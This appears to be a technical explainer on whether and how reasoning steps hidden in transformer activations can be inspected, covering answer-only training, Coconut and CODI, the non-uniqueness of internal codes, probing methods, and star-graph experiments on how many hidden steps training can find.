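# Inspecting hidden reasoning steps in transformers trained only on the final answer

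## Latent reasoning steps and training on the final answer

Latent reasoning is multi-step computation that a language model carries out in its internal activations, without writing the steps out as text. Given the problem 12 × 34, a model can write 48 + 360 before it gives 408, or it can give 408 straight away. Written steps like these are called a chain of thought, and anyone can check them. When the model gives only 408, its activations may still encode the intermediate values 48 and 360, or it may have reached 408 another way, and the output does not show which. The uncertainty is greatest when developers train the model on the final answer alone, because that training does not specify what the activations should encode.

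### What one forward pass can carry

A transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, splits text into tokens (words, parts of words or single digits) and converts each token into a vector. The vector has 768 numbers in the small version of GPT-2, a 2019 model still used in much of the research on latent reasoning. A stack of layers then updates the vectors. In each layer, attention adds a weighted combination of information from other positions to the vector at each position, and a small feed-forward network then processes each position separately. In *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, Chen, Peng and Wu (2024) model attention as an exchange of messages between positions and the feed-forward network as local computation on the messages received. In a typical language model, a position receives information only from itself and earlier positions.

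A latent state is the vector at one position after one layer. After the last layer, an output layer multiplies the latent state h by a matrix W and applies softmax, so that softmax(Wh) gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary. A forward pass is one run through all the layers. The system then picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the next pass.

Within a pass, information moves up the layers and forward along the text, never back down. If layer 20 produces the 360, layer 21 can use it but layer 5 cannot. Once the model writes "360", the next pass takes in the new token at the bottom, so layer 5 can use it too. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) describes this kind of feedback as carrying signals from deep layers to shallow ones.

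Chen and colleagues proved a hard limit of this kind. In their task, the prompt contains L lookup tables, and the entry found in one table determines where to look in the next. For any fixed L, a model with L layers can do this only if its width grows as a power of the prompt length. With one more layer, a parameter count that grows only polylogarithmically is enough. A single layer is also enough if the model can write down the L intermediate results. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) shows more generally that a constant-depth transformer with T written steps can solve any problem that a Boolean circuit of size T solves, while without written steps it can solve only a much smaller class of problems.

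One layer need not correspond to one reasoning step. To find whether a string of 1,024 binary digits contains an odd number of ones, a person would keep a running tally and update it about a thousand times. A transformer can combine digits into pairs in its first layer and pairs into fours in its second, and finish in ten layers. An inspector who looks for each step of the textbook method in successive layers may therefore not find it, because the network can reach the answer without those steps. Composing functions in general plausibly requires depth proportional to the number of functions, but *A First-Principles Theory of Slow Thinking and Active Perception* (2026) lists this as an open conjecture.

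A newer measure, from *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026), counts elementary operations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers, instead of layers. It is the length of the longest chain of these operations between one interpretable point and the next, and the interpretable points are normally the tokens. For Google's Gemma 3 models at maximum text length, the upper bounds range from 4,490 operations in the 1B model to 11,662 in the 27B model. The architecture fixes most of this depth, and doubling the text length adds only 20 operations to the largest model's bound. These bounds limit how many operations could happen in sequence between two tokens, but they are little evidence of how much reasoning does happen there.

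### Where latent steps can occur

A latent step is one stage of a multi-step computation that a model carries out in its latent states. In the simplest case, these steps happen across the layers of an ordinary forward pass. For example, to name the birthplace of a film's director, a model might retrieve the director in its earlier layers and the birthplace in its later ones. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) cites work by Yang and colleagues from the same year that recovered the intermediate answer to such two-hop questions from the hidden representations.

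Developers can also give the model more positions to compute at by inserting tokens that carry no content, such as rows of dots, counting sequences, or a special pause token with a learned vector. This filler allows more parallel computation but does not lengthen the longest chain of dependent operations much, because the filler is known in advance and every position still has the same number of layers above it. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) showed that small transformers could learn to use filler, but according to *Reading Between the Dots* (2026), they did so only with training traces that suited parallel computation. Earlier tests on commercial models had found no benefit, but filler can now help frontier models. The same 2026 paper reports Ryan Greenblatt's finding that 300 counting tokens raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on three-hop questions from 18% to 34%, with no training for the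 purpose.

Continuous thoughts do lengthen the chain of sequential computation. A continuous thought is a latent state that the model receives as its next input in place of a word. Each one leaves the top layer and re-enters at the bottom, so a model with L layers that produces n continuous thoughts before its answer can run up to (n + 1) × L layers in sequence without producing a token in between. Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat continuous thoughts as uninterpretable, which steeply increases the opaque depth. They add that this assumption could be wrong, since someone might manage to decode the thoughts. Their measure of hidden computation therefore depends partly on how good the available reading methods are.

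A looped model, also called a recurrent-depth model, applies the same block of layers to the state at each position several times before it produces a token. This adds depth without adding positions, and each pass through the block can serve as a latent step.

### The answer-only loss

Let x be the question, z the latent states that the model produces before it answers, and y₁ to y_N the tokens of the correct answer. Answer-only training, or outcome supervision, adjusts the network's weights to reduce

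$$L = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(y_i \mid x, z, y_1, \ldots, y_{i-1})$$

Suppose the answer is 408, with one token per digit, and the model assigns the correct digits probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95. The loss is then 0.11 + 0.22 + 0.05 = 0.38, and raising any of the three probabilities lowers it.

In this formula, the latent states z appear only to the right of the bar, as conditions, so training changes them only through their effect on the answer tokens. Training problems often come with a gold trace, the reference sequence of correct intermediate steps (here 48 and 360), but the formula doesn't include it. It has no term for the distance between z and the correct steps, for whether a reader could recover 48 from a latent state, or for the order in which the intermediate values arise. It also has no penalty for producing the right answer without using z.

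Step supervision, or process supervision, trains the model on its intermediate steps as well as its final answer. *SIM-CoT* (2025) introduced a version for continuous thoughts that attaches a decoder to each latent state during training and adds a loss of roughly the form −Σ log p(s_k | z_k), where z_k is the k-th latent state and s_k is the k-th step of the gold trace. If the decoder cannot reproduce a step from its latent state, the loss increases even when the final answer is right.

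Researchers first drew this distinction for solutions written in words, before continuous thoughts existed. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, compared the two kinds of feedback on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. A model trained only on whether its final answers were right got 23.5% of them wrong, about the same as the 22.3% for a model that imitated human-written solutions. Among solutions with correct answers, human annotators found at least one faulty step in 19.8% of those from the outcome-trained model and 11.4% of those from the imitation-trained model. The annotators disagreed a good deal, so the size of that gap is uncertain.

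*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) applied the same terms to reward models, which score solutions that another model has written. People labelled 800,000 individual steps as positive, negative or neutral, and the reward model trained on those labels picked out correct solutions more reliably than one trained on final answers. Researchers still use these terms in reinforcement learning. For example, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines an outcome reward as 1 when a checker accepts the final answer and a process reward as a sum of scores over the steps.

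In all of this work, the steps were text. Uesato's annotators could therefore read them and find faulty reasoning behind a correct answer, regardless of what the training had rewarded. Nobody can measure an error rate for latent steps until there is a method for reading them.

### How Coconut is trained and run

Coconut and CODI, two methods for training continuous thoughts, recur throughout the research. Both use problems with gold traces to train a model that ultimately writes only the answer.

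Coconut (Chain of Continuous Thought) takes its training schedule from *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, by Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024). They first trained a model to write out all its working, then deleted the working from the front, one token at a time in their illustration, and continued training after each deletion. For 12 × 34, the model at first writes the working, 8 4 + 0 6 3, and then the answer, 8 0 4 (the digits are reversed, which makes the arithmetic easier to learn). After six deletions, it goes directly from question to answer. Each deletion changes the loss abruptly and can destabilize training, so they reset the optimizer, the algorithm that updates the weights, each time. They also occasionally removed a few tokens ahead of schedule to smooth the transition.

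Hao and colleagues kept the gradual removal, and the resets, but put continuous thoughts where the deleted text had been. At stage k, k × c continuous thoughts replace the first k written steps; for GSM8K they set c to 2. A problem whose gold trace is 10 ÷ 5 = 2, 2 × 2 = 4, 6 × 4 = 24 goes through these stages:

| Stage | Between the question and the text | Text that the loss scores |
|---|---|---|
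| 0 | nothing | 10 ÷ 5 = 2, 2 × 2 = 4, 6 × 4 = 24, answer 24 |
| 1 | 2 continuous thoughts | 2 × 2 = 4, 6 × 4 = 24, answer 24 |
| 2 | 4 continuous thoughts | 6 × 4 = 24, answer 24 |
| 3 | 6 continuous thoughts | answer 24 |

A further stage keeps six thoughts and deletes any remaining text from longer traces. The loss excludes the question and the thoughts. *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) summarises the objective at stage k as the average of −log p(s_{k+1}, …, s_M | h_k, x), where M is the number of written steps and h_k is the latent state that replaces the first k; in practice the loss also covers the answer tokens. Hao and colleagues stress that this objective does not push a thought to compress the step it replaced. The thought has to help predict what comes afterwards, and a state that does so without recognisably encoding "10 ÷ 5 = 2" achieves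 an equally low loss.

Training is slow because each thought depends on the previous one. Computing n thoughts takes n forward passes, and computing the loss on the remaining text takes one more. At inference, the system places an opening marker after the question, runs a fixed number of continuous thoughts, and inserts a closing marker, after which the model generates text. Hao and colleagues also tried a classifier that decided when to end the latent steps, and it worked about as well as a fixed number. The model outputs no text during these steps, but one can still compute softmax(Wh) from a thought to see which words are most probable.

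Only the final stage trains on the answer alone. On the published GSM8K schedule, that stage takes up about 35 of the 50 epochs (passes through the training data). It starts from weights trained in earlier stages, where the loss also included the later written steps. Those earlier stages matter, because training with the final-stage loss from the start did no better than using no reasoning steps at all.

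### How CODI is trained and run

Shen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *CODI*, dropped the stages. One model, with one set of weights, does two jobs on every training problem. As the teacher it takes the question and learns to write the gold trace and the answer. As the student it takes the question, produces six continuous thoughts and learns to write the answer. Each thought goes through a small two-layer network and a normalisation step before it returns as input. The total loss is a weighted sum:

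$$L = \alpha L_{\text{teacher}} + \beta L_{\text{student}} + \gamma L_{\text{KD}}$$

L_student is the answer-only loss given above, averaged over the answer tokens. L_KD links the two jobs by comparing the student's latent state with the teacher's at the colon in "The answer is:", a prompt that both versions reach. It is the absolute difference between the two states, averaged over all layers. Training treats the teacher's values as constants, so this term pulls the student towards the teacher and not the reverse. The colon was chosen because of evidence that the token just before an answer encodes a lot about it, and because of an approximate derivation (it leaves out the softmax in attention) in which written working adds a vector to the state at that position. The student can learn to reproduce this shift without the text.

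Shen and colleagues also delete the last step of the gold trace from the teacher's input. If the input included 6 × 4 = 24, the teacher could copy 24 from that step, and its latent state at the colon would reflect copying instead of the calculation. When the step was left in, GPT-2's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 43.7% to 31.7%.

At inference, the teacher's task is no longer needed. The model takes the question and an opening marker, produces its six thoughts, and writes the answer after the system inserts the closing marker.

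Papers differ in how they describe the amount of supervision this provides. Cui, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?*, classify both Coconut and CODI as weakly supervised. *SIM-CoT* calls Coconut's supervision answer-level and CODI's "trajectory-level". Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, describe CODI as aligning hidden states "at specific reasoning steps". "Weakly supervised" best fits CODI's loss, because the loss aligns one position, after all the thoughts have finished, and none of the six thoughts has a target of its own. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that the training signal for the first thought therefore has to travel back through six or more steps.

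### What an inspector has to establish

For all of these kinds of model, the order of the questions matters because a wrong answer to an early one can make the later work useless. For example, a latent state may be fully readable but have no influence on the output.

1. What did training constrain? This means finding the loss for every stage of training, and checking whether gold traces entered it and at which positions.
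2. Do the latent steps affect the answer? The model may rely on a shortcut, a way to reach the right answer on the test data without the intended steps. The basic tool is activation patching: replace a latent state with another and observe how the output changes.
3. What do the latent states contain? Vocabulary projection (the "logit lens") passes a latent state through the output layer to see which words it favours. A probe is a small model that learns to predict a chosen quantity, such as the 48, from latent states.
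4. Does the reading hold up? A counterfactual edit changes the problem slightly so that the correct answer changes in a known way. If 12 × 34 becomes 12 × 35, the decoded 48 should become 60 and the 360 should stay. The reading can also go out of date through drift, the movement of latent states away from a reference, whether over training, along a chain of latent steps or over repeated passes of a looped model.
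5. Can training keep the steps in a readable form, and what does that cost in accuracy?
6. Which of these checks can anyone still carry out on a deployed model, where there may be no gold trace and no access to the activations?

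## What a loss on the answer fixes inside a network and what it leaves open

The answer-only loss scores only the answer tokens, so two networks that always give those tokens the same probabilities have the same loss. Their latent states could still differ a great deal, and an inspector needs to know this before reading them.

### Equivalent internal codes

Suppose one part of a network produces a latent state h, and the next part multiplies it by a matrix R. Take any invertible matrix M, change the first part so that it produces Mh, and replace R with RM⁻¹. The next part then computes

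$$(RM^{-1})(Mh) = Rh$$

which is what it computed before. Every output stays the same, and so does the loss, although the numbers in the latent state may have changed completely. For a state of 768 numbers, M has 768² = 589,824 entries to vary. Training does settle on one code, but the random starting weights and the optimizer decide which, because the loss is equal for all of them.

An attention head can represent information differently without changing the transformer's output at all. In each head, one matrix turns the vector at each position into a "value", the head takes a weighted average of the values, and a second matrix maps the result back. If an invertible matrix recodes all the values, it recodes their average in the same way, and the second matrix can be adjusted to undo the recoding. For this reason, *On a group of invariances in a class of functions* (2026) concludes that individual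 heads and value directions are not uniquely identifiable. A value in GPT-2 small has 64 numbers, so the recoding matrix for each of its 144 heads has 4,096 free parameters.

A partial converse holds for the state that goes into the output layer. *All or None* (2024) reviews earlier proofs that if two models give the same next-token probabilities, and these states have the same size and vary in enough directions, then an invertible matrix maps one model's states to the other's. A linear probe could therefore read the same quantities from either model. This helps little with latent steps, because the answer-only loss scores no token at those positions, so two models can agree on every answer even when no matrix maps one model's latent states to the other's.

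### Three networks that compute (a + b)c

Suppose three networks compute (a + b)c. For a = 3, b = 4 and c = 5, the answer is 35 and the textbook intermediate value is 7. Network A stores a + b = 7 and multiplies it by c. Network B stores 10 − 2(a + b) = −4, and a later layer decodes this as (10 + 4)/2 = 7 before multiplying by c. Network C stores ac = 15 and bc = 20 and adds them. All three networks give the same answer for all values of a, b and c, so a loss on the answer alone cannot distinguish them.

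An inspector looking for the 7 would get these readings:

| Network | Stored values | Vocabulary projection | Linear probe for a + b | Strong nonlinear probe for a + b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| B | −4 | −4 | 7 | 7 |
| C | 15 and 20, with c = 5 | 15 and 20 | about 8.1 | 7 |

The vocabulary projection column assumes that each network stores a number along the direction the output layer uses for that number's token. If network A stored 7 along another direction, the projection would not reveal it in network A either.

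To train a linear probe, the inspector collects latent states from many problems, labels each with its a + b, and fits a weighted sum to those labels. For network B, the correct fit is 5 − h/2, which gives 7 when h = −4. B's code is a rescaled and shifted version of A's, and a linear probe can always undo rescaling and shifting.

Network C is harder to judge. Suppose its latent state also carries c. Then a + b equals (ac + bc)/c, but a linear probe can't perform that division because it only computes a weighted sum. If a, b and c are independent and equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 10, the best linear probe is 11 + (ac + bc − 11c)/7. It gives 8.1 in the example and accounts for 79% of the variance in a + b, which looks like good evidence for a step that the network does not perform. If the inspector uses only problems with c = 5, the division becomes multiplication by a constant,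 and the best linear probe gives exactly 7 in the example.

A strong nonlinear probe can learn to divide. It takes 15, 20 and 5 from network C and returns 7, but the probe itself computes the 7. Given the question alone, such a probe could also return 7 by adding 3 and 4. Its success shows only that the state contains enough information to work out a + b, not that the network did so. Without c, the state doesn't contain enough information, because the stored 15 and 20 could come from 3, 4 and 5 or from 15, 20 and 1.

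Network C's solution, 3 × 5 = 15, 4 × 5 = 20, 15 + 20 = 35, is valid. When Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) search latent states for gold traces in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, they allow for alternative solutions by adding other valid traces to the one supplied with each problem, which gives a median of five per problem.

Experiments on real networks have found the same ambiguity. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) reports that several circuits (subsets of a network) could replicate the same behaviour, that a single circuit could have several interpretations, and that several algorithms could be causally aligned with the same network. The last result is the most troublesome for inspection, because it suggests that finding one algorithm that passes a causal test does not rule out the others.

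The similarities among a network's latent states also don't reliably show which function it computes. Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, studied small networks that solve XOR, the task of detecting when exactly one of two inputs is on. They measured how similar the internal states were for each pair of inputs. Networks computing the same function could have nearly uncorrelated patterns of similarity, and networks computing different functions could have highly correlated ones. One way this can happen is by adding a neuron whose output weight is zero, which changes the internal state but not the answer. Wider networks have more room for such neurons.

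### What narrows the choice in practice

Theiss and colleagues prove that, for networks with one hidden layer and under certain conditions, choosing the version of a network with the smallest total squared weights removes part of the freedom and leaves only one pattern of similarities. In that version, neurons that contribute nothing drop out, and each remaining feature counts in proportion to its contribution to the function. Coconut and CODI training includes weight decay, which shrinks weights a little at every update but need not reach the minimum. Even a unique pattern of similarities would not identify the direction that stands for 7, because rotating all the states together leaves their similarities unchanged.

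The architecture of a transformer imposes firmer limits. A residual connection adds each layer's output to a running vector, and later layers read the sum. If one layer wrote in a new code while the others kept the old one, the sum would mix the two, so any exact recoding has to use the same M throughout. Normalisation limits M further. In its simplest form, it divides the vector by its overall size, which rotations preserve and stretching does not. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, work out the recodings that remain:

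- any invertible matrix inside an attention head;
- reordering of the neurons in a feed-forward network (some activation functions permit slightly more);
- one rotation or reflection of the running vector for the entire model.

At GPT-2's width, that single rotation still has 294,528 free parameters. Theus and colleagues used these recodings to align independently trained GPT-2 models and could then interpolate between the models' weights with little or no rise in loss, because much of the apparent difference between the models was a difference in encoding.

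A global rotation O does not affect vocabulary projection, because it changes the output layer as well as the states. The projection computes (WOᵀ)(Oh) = Wh and shows the same words as before. The problems come from local codes. A feed-forward network can turn −4 into 7 between the layer that writes the value and the layer that uses it, and neither residual connections nor normalisation prevents this. Networks B and C could both exist inside an ordinary transformer.

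Pretraining on text makes some codes easier to learn than others. A pretrained model already has a direction that its output layer decodes as "7" and lower layers that can process a 7 in the input. Fine-tuning can reuse both with small changes to the weights, whereas B's code would require the model to learn new ways to write and read the digit. The model could still learn B, but gradient descent from pretrained weights seems more likely to find A. Dilgren and Wiegreffe cite a comparison by Rizvi-Martel and colleagues that fits this view. On a logic task called ProsQA, models trained from scratch for latent reasoning searched many paths in parallel, while models fine-tuned for it did not. It is unclear whether the from-scratch result extends beyond two-layer models.

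GPT-2 uses the same matrix to convert input tokens into vectors and to score output tokens. A latent state that scores highly for "7" therefore has a large component along the vector that the lowest layer receives when "7" is an input token.

This matters most when the model feeds a latent state back as its next input. In Coconut, Hao and colleagues take the state after the final normalisation, which controls its magnitude, and feed it to layers that learned in pretraining to process token vectors. Those layers are therefore suited from the start to thoughts that resemble token vectors. In CODI, the output and input codes can differ more, because a two-layer network between them can translate one into the other. A looped model faces a related constraint, because its block takes its own output as input. If the original block computes F(h), a recoded block has to compute MF(M⁻¹h), with the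 same M for input and output. This keeps the code consistent from pass to pass, but it may still be unreadable.

### What each training regime constrains

The remaining differences come from the training loss. *What Makes Effective Supervision in Latent Chain-of-Thought* (Chen, Leong and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of extra supervision. Trajectory supervision requires the latent states so far to predict later written steps. Space supervision requires each latent state to preserve information about its own step. The table applies this distinction to (3 + 4) × 5, with the gold trace 3 + 4 = 7, 7 × 5 = 35.

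| Training regime | What the loss scores | What this constrains | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-only | The answer | The states and the question together must lead to 35 | The content, order and code of the latent steps; networks A, B and C tie |
| Staged replacement of written steps (Coconut) | The remaining written steps and the answer; in the last stage, the answer alone | In the early stages, the states must help the model write "7 × 5 = 35" | The code of each state; in the last stage, everything that answer-only training leaves open |
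| Distillation (CODI) | The teacher's written steps and answer, the student's answer, and the distance between their states before the answer | The student's state at one position, in every layer | What each continuous thought contains, and in what order |
| A loss at every pass (looped models) | The answer after each pass | The output layer must be able to read an answer from every pass | How the model reaches the answer, and where it keeps values such as 7 |
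| Reconstruction of steps | Each written step, as a decoder recovers it from the matching latent state, usually together with the answer | The state must carry enough information for the decoder to write "3 + 4 = 7" | The code, because the decoder learns it alongside the model |

Staged replacement favours network A more than do the other regimes that give the thoughts no targets of their own. Once continuous thoughts have replaced the first written step, the model must next write 7. A model that has stored −4 or the pair 15 and 20 would need further computation to produce it. But the question remains visible, so the model could add 3 and 4 again without having stored their sum. There is no longer any direct pressure to have a 7 ready once the last written step is removed.

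In CODI, the teacher attends to a written step such as "3 + 4 = 7" (its input omits the last step of the trace), and the student has to match the teacher's resulting state just before the answer. The simplest way to do this may well be to compute 7 in one of the thoughts, but any other thoughts that produce the same state have the same distillation loss. The target also moves during training because the teacher and student share weights.

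A loss at every pass can still use only the final answer as its target, so calling it "supervised at every step" can mislead. For example, if the final answer is 35 and an intermediate value is 7, the loss increases when the output layer decodes the state after pass 1 to 7. The model can still store 7 in directions that don't affect the output. This training makes the states readable as successive guesses at the answer, so an inspector who projects them onto the vocabulary may find no intermediate values. A trainer who has gold traces could instead set 7 as the target for pass 1, which would be step supervision.

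Reconstruction is the only regime in the table that requires each state to carry its own step, but it has the same weakness as the strong probe. Chen and colleagues train the decoder jointly with the main model and do not require the latent state to resemble any token vector. A decoder that is powerful enough could write "3 + 4 = 7" from network C's 15, 20 and 5. They also consider a stricter alternative, which penalises the squared distance between a latent state and the average of the token vectors in its written step:

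$$L_{\text{match}} = \lVert z_t - e_t \rVert^2$$

Here z_t is the latent state and e_t is the average. This fixes the code, but an average ignores word order, so "7 − 4 = 3" and "7 − 3 = 4" have the same target. The stricter loss performed worse than reconstruction on GSM8K.

Many training runs combine several of these losses or, like Coconut's, switch between them, so "trained only on the answer" may describe just the final stage. An inspector should get the loss for each stage, the weights the run started from, and the path by which latent states return to the input. It also helps to know whether the model ever learned to write the steps out.

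### The best-studied models saw gold traces

Coconut and CODI both learned from gold traces, and most of the evidence that latent states are readable comes from these two methods. Their usual arithmetic training set, GSM8k-Aug, has about 385,000 problems, with traces that Shen and colleagues describe as bare equations without natural language. Part of training therefore taught the weights that later produce continuous thoughts to generate sequences such as "3 + 4 = 7", and inspectors then look for these same numbers in the latent states. Finding a 7 there is less surprising than finding one in a model trained only on questions and answers.

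Dilgren and Wiegreffe decoded gold traces from many correctly answered problems, but they warn that this result may be an artifact of training on those traces. They add that vocabulary projection may not work on models with a weaker natural-language prior, such as models that learn latent reasoning during pretraining.

Researchers disagree somewhat about how strong that prior is in CODI. In *Can we interpret latent reasoning using current mechanistic interpretability tools?*, Cywinski, Bussmann and colleagues chose CODI partly because they considered the prior in its latent vectors relatively weak. But they also suggest that learning to reason in text and in latent vectors at the same time may lead the model to reason similarly in both. They expect that reinforcement learning without a teacher that writes its steps could produce "more alien representations". Both views have some merit, but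 the joint training on written steps seems to influence CODI strongly enough that its readability is poor evidence about models trained without written steps.

The obvious test is to train a model on answers alone and apply the same reading methods. So far that comparison is hard to interpret, because Chen and colleagues, like Hao and colleagues before them, found no benefit from latent steps in models trained this way. If the methods detect no 7 in such a model, the model may represent the 7 in an unfamiliar way, or it may never have learned the calculation.

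## How many hidden steps answer-only training can find

Before reading any latent states, an inspector can judge from a model's training whether the model could have learned the calculation. The network must be able to represent the calculation, meaning that some setting of its weights would carry it out, and gradient descent must find such a setting. The second condition is often harder to meet when the loss scores only the answer.

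### What the layers allow

*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) proves limits on what a model can represent, and these hold for any training method. The paper defines a task's ceiling as the best accuracy that any circuit of fixed depth can reach on it, which a single forward pass cannot exceed. In one task, a model must find the combined effect of a sequence of rearrangements of five objects. Small transformers that answered without written steps did well on short sequences and fell to chance on long ones. Models with more layers handled longer sequences before they failed.

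Searching a graph needs far fewer layers. In *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, Ma and Sojoudi (2026) construct weights that let a transformer with k ≥ 3 layers look ahead 1 + 2^(k−3) steps. Each extra layer roughly doubles the reach because it joins stretches of path found by the previous layer. Eight layers give 33 steps, provided the network is wide enough to keep track of every node. The construction does not show that training would find these weights. Their proof about learning covers only two-layer transformers trained on carefully chosen examples with the search written out.

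### The star-graph task

Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, measured how many hidden steps training actually finds. They used star graphs, a test from Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*. A star graph has a source node in the middle and k branches of m nodes each. The model receives the edges in random order, the source, and a target at the end of one branch. It must name the first node on that branch.

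Here is a graph with two branches of three nodes:

- Edges: 7–4, 5–8, 1–7, 2–9, 5–1, 8–2
- Source: 5
- Target: 9

The easiest method is to work backwards. Node 9 connects to node 2, node 2 to node 8, and node 8 to the source, so the answer is 8. Xu and colleagues count these three edges as three steps. The model has to take all three within one forward pass, because the first token it writes is the answer.

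A model that picks a neighbour of the source at random chooses between nodes 8 and 1 and is right half the time. A model can't do better by looking at their immediate surroundings, because both nodes touch the source, appear in two edges and begin branches of the same length. The node labels are random in every graph, so memorising old graphs does not help with new ones. Xu and colleagues leave out branches of two nodes, because in those the target's only neighbour is the answer.

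Many graph tasks lack this symmetry, so a high score on them is weak evidence that a model searches the graph. On one such task, *Not All Thinking is Created Equal* (2026) reports that models trained to answer directly relied substantially on how many edges pointed into each candidate answer.

Since chance accuracy depends on the number of branches, Xu and colleagues convert accuracy into a skill score:

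$$\text{skill} = \frac{\text{accuracy} - 1/k}{1 - 1/k}$$

Skill is scaled so that guessing scores 0 and perfect performance scores 1. An accuracy of 70% gives a skill of 0.4 with two branches and 0.67 with ten. The experiments covered 2, 3, 4, 5 and 10 branches at each depth. A depth counted as reached if a model beat chance for at least one of these branch counts, at a strict significance level of 10⁻⁵. Even so, a model can "reach" five steps while failing most five-step graphs.

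### What training found

Each training run used a single depth and a single number of branches, and its loss scored only the answer. The model therefore couldn't learn short searches first and then extend them.

| Model | Training graphs | Deepest level reached | Branch counts solved at that depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformer, trained from scratch | 100,000 | 3 | 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10,000 | 3 | all five |
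| Qwen2.5-32B | 2,000 | 4 | all five |
| Qwen3-8B | 10,000 | 4 | 3, 4, 5, 10 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2,000 | 5 | 4, 5 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 5 | 2, 3, 5, 10 |

The small transformer has eight layers and 1.6 million parameters. It performed at chance on every four-step graph, far short of the 33 steps that Ma and Sojoudi's construction allows for eight layers. Versions with 16 and 32 layers did no better, whereas extra layers did extend the range in He and colleagues' experiment. If a model fails at some depth and adding layers doesn't help, it is more likely that training didn't find a solution than that the model can't represent one.

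The model first learned to name some neighbour of the source, which gives chance accuracy. It then either jumped to near-perfect accuracy or stayed at chance on new graphs while it memorised the training set. A falling training loss therefore does not show that the model is learning the hidden steps.

The ceilings for the larger models are uncertain. Qwen3-8B solved four-step graphs with ten branches but was at chance with two, and GPT-4o solved five-step graphs with five branches but not with four. Since the models failed on easier searches than ones they solved, luck in training probably played a part, and one failed run is weak evidence that a model can't learn to search to a given depth. *On the Trainability of Masked Diffusion Language Models via Blockwise Locality* (2026) found similar variation in models that can fill in text out of order, with some runs solving star graphs and others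 stalling. GPT-4o was also trained on only 100 graphs. Xu and colleagues doubt that more data would remove the ceiling, because the failures are so abrupt, but they can't rule it out.

Xu and colleagues could not fine-tune GPT-5.4, so they tested it with its written reasoning switched off. It reached five steps with instructions alone and seven with three solved examples in the prompt. The five is probably an underestimate, because its average skill at six steps was 0.19, which a test with 100 graphs per setting and such a strict significance level could not distinguish from chance. Xu and colleagues treat the seven as a lower bound on what fine-tuning would discover. But GPT-5.4 may have learned to trace paths by training on written reasoning earlier, in which case the seven would not measure answer-only discovery.

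### Running a strategy further than training can find it

Xu and colleagues also took models that had learned from one depth and tested them on deeper graphs without further training. Models trained on five steps stayed above chance up to eight, yet models trained directly on six, seven or eight steps never got above chance. In the detailed results, GPT-4o's limit is four steps beyond its training depth, which would be nine.

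This is the best evidence that discovering hidden steps during training is a separate problem from executing them. Training on five-step graphs produced weights that solve some eight-step graphs, but training on eight-step graphs themselves did not.

The number of steps a model can execute is also limited. On deeper graphs, 95% of Qwen2.5-7B's wrong answers were nodes on the correct branch but past the first one. It seems to have worked backwards from the target and stopped too early. An inspector can do this kind of error analysis without access to activations.

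The difficulty almost disappeared when models wrote out their steps. Xu and colleagues trained models to write the path backwards from the target, so that the last node written was the answer. All the pretrained models trained this way learned the method within about 20 updates and solved 20-step graphs, the deepest tested. The small transformer also solved most 20-step graphs, though not those with ten branches.

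They then removed the written nodes gradually, as Deng and colleagues had done for multiplication. The small transformer learned to solve six-step graphs with two branches in a single forward pass, twice the depth it reached with answer-only training. With three or more branches, it still solved no more than three steps. Two branches are a special case because a model can follow one and choose the other by elimination. Gradual removal can therefore produce hidden steps that answer-only training missed, but here it did so only for graphs with two branches.

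### Why earlier results seemed to conflict

Bachmann and Nagarajan had reported that models failed completely on star graphs when trained to write the whole path from source to target, with a loss on every node. During training, the model sees the correct earlier nodes, which creates a shortcut. In the example above, once 8 has appeared, the edge 8–2 identifies the next node. Only the first node requires search, and the loss on the others soon stops providing a useful signal.

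Bachmann and Nagarajan trained transformers and a recurrent Mamba model on 200,000 graphs, but the models still chose the correct first node no more often than chance. When given a random neighbour of the source as the first node, the models followed that branch to its end on most graphs, whether or not it led to the target. Models that learned to write the path in reverse could solve the task.

A later experiment in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) supports this account. With ordinary training on whole paths, accuracy stayed at 50% on star graphs. It improved with more data and larger models on binary trees, where every node along the path branches, so the previous node does not determine the next.

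Xu and colleagues removed the shortcut by scoring only the first node. That alone should not make the first node easy to learn, because a model that has mastered the shortcut also has only that node left to learn. Depth explains more of the disagreement. According to *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024), Bachmann and Nagarajan saw failure on graphs as small as two branches of length five. Their length includes the source, so these graphs have depth four in Xu's count, and Xu's small transformer also failed at that depth. Xu and colleagues point out that the earlier work had not looked at shallower graphs.

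Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2024) had much better results in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*. They trained six-layer models on graphs that required up to 20 steps of look-ahead, with every depth equally common, and the models were almost perfect at every depth. The loss scored only the next node on the path, so this was also answer-only training.

Xu and colleagues attribute the difference to the mixture of problem depths in training. A model earns credit on a shallow problem by getting one or two lookups right, and a slightly deeper problem then needs just one more lookup of the same kind. If every training problem has six steps, the model gets no credit until all six lookups work. Anyone inspecting a model trained only on answers should therefore also check how much the problems varied in depth, because easy problems can partly replace step supervision.

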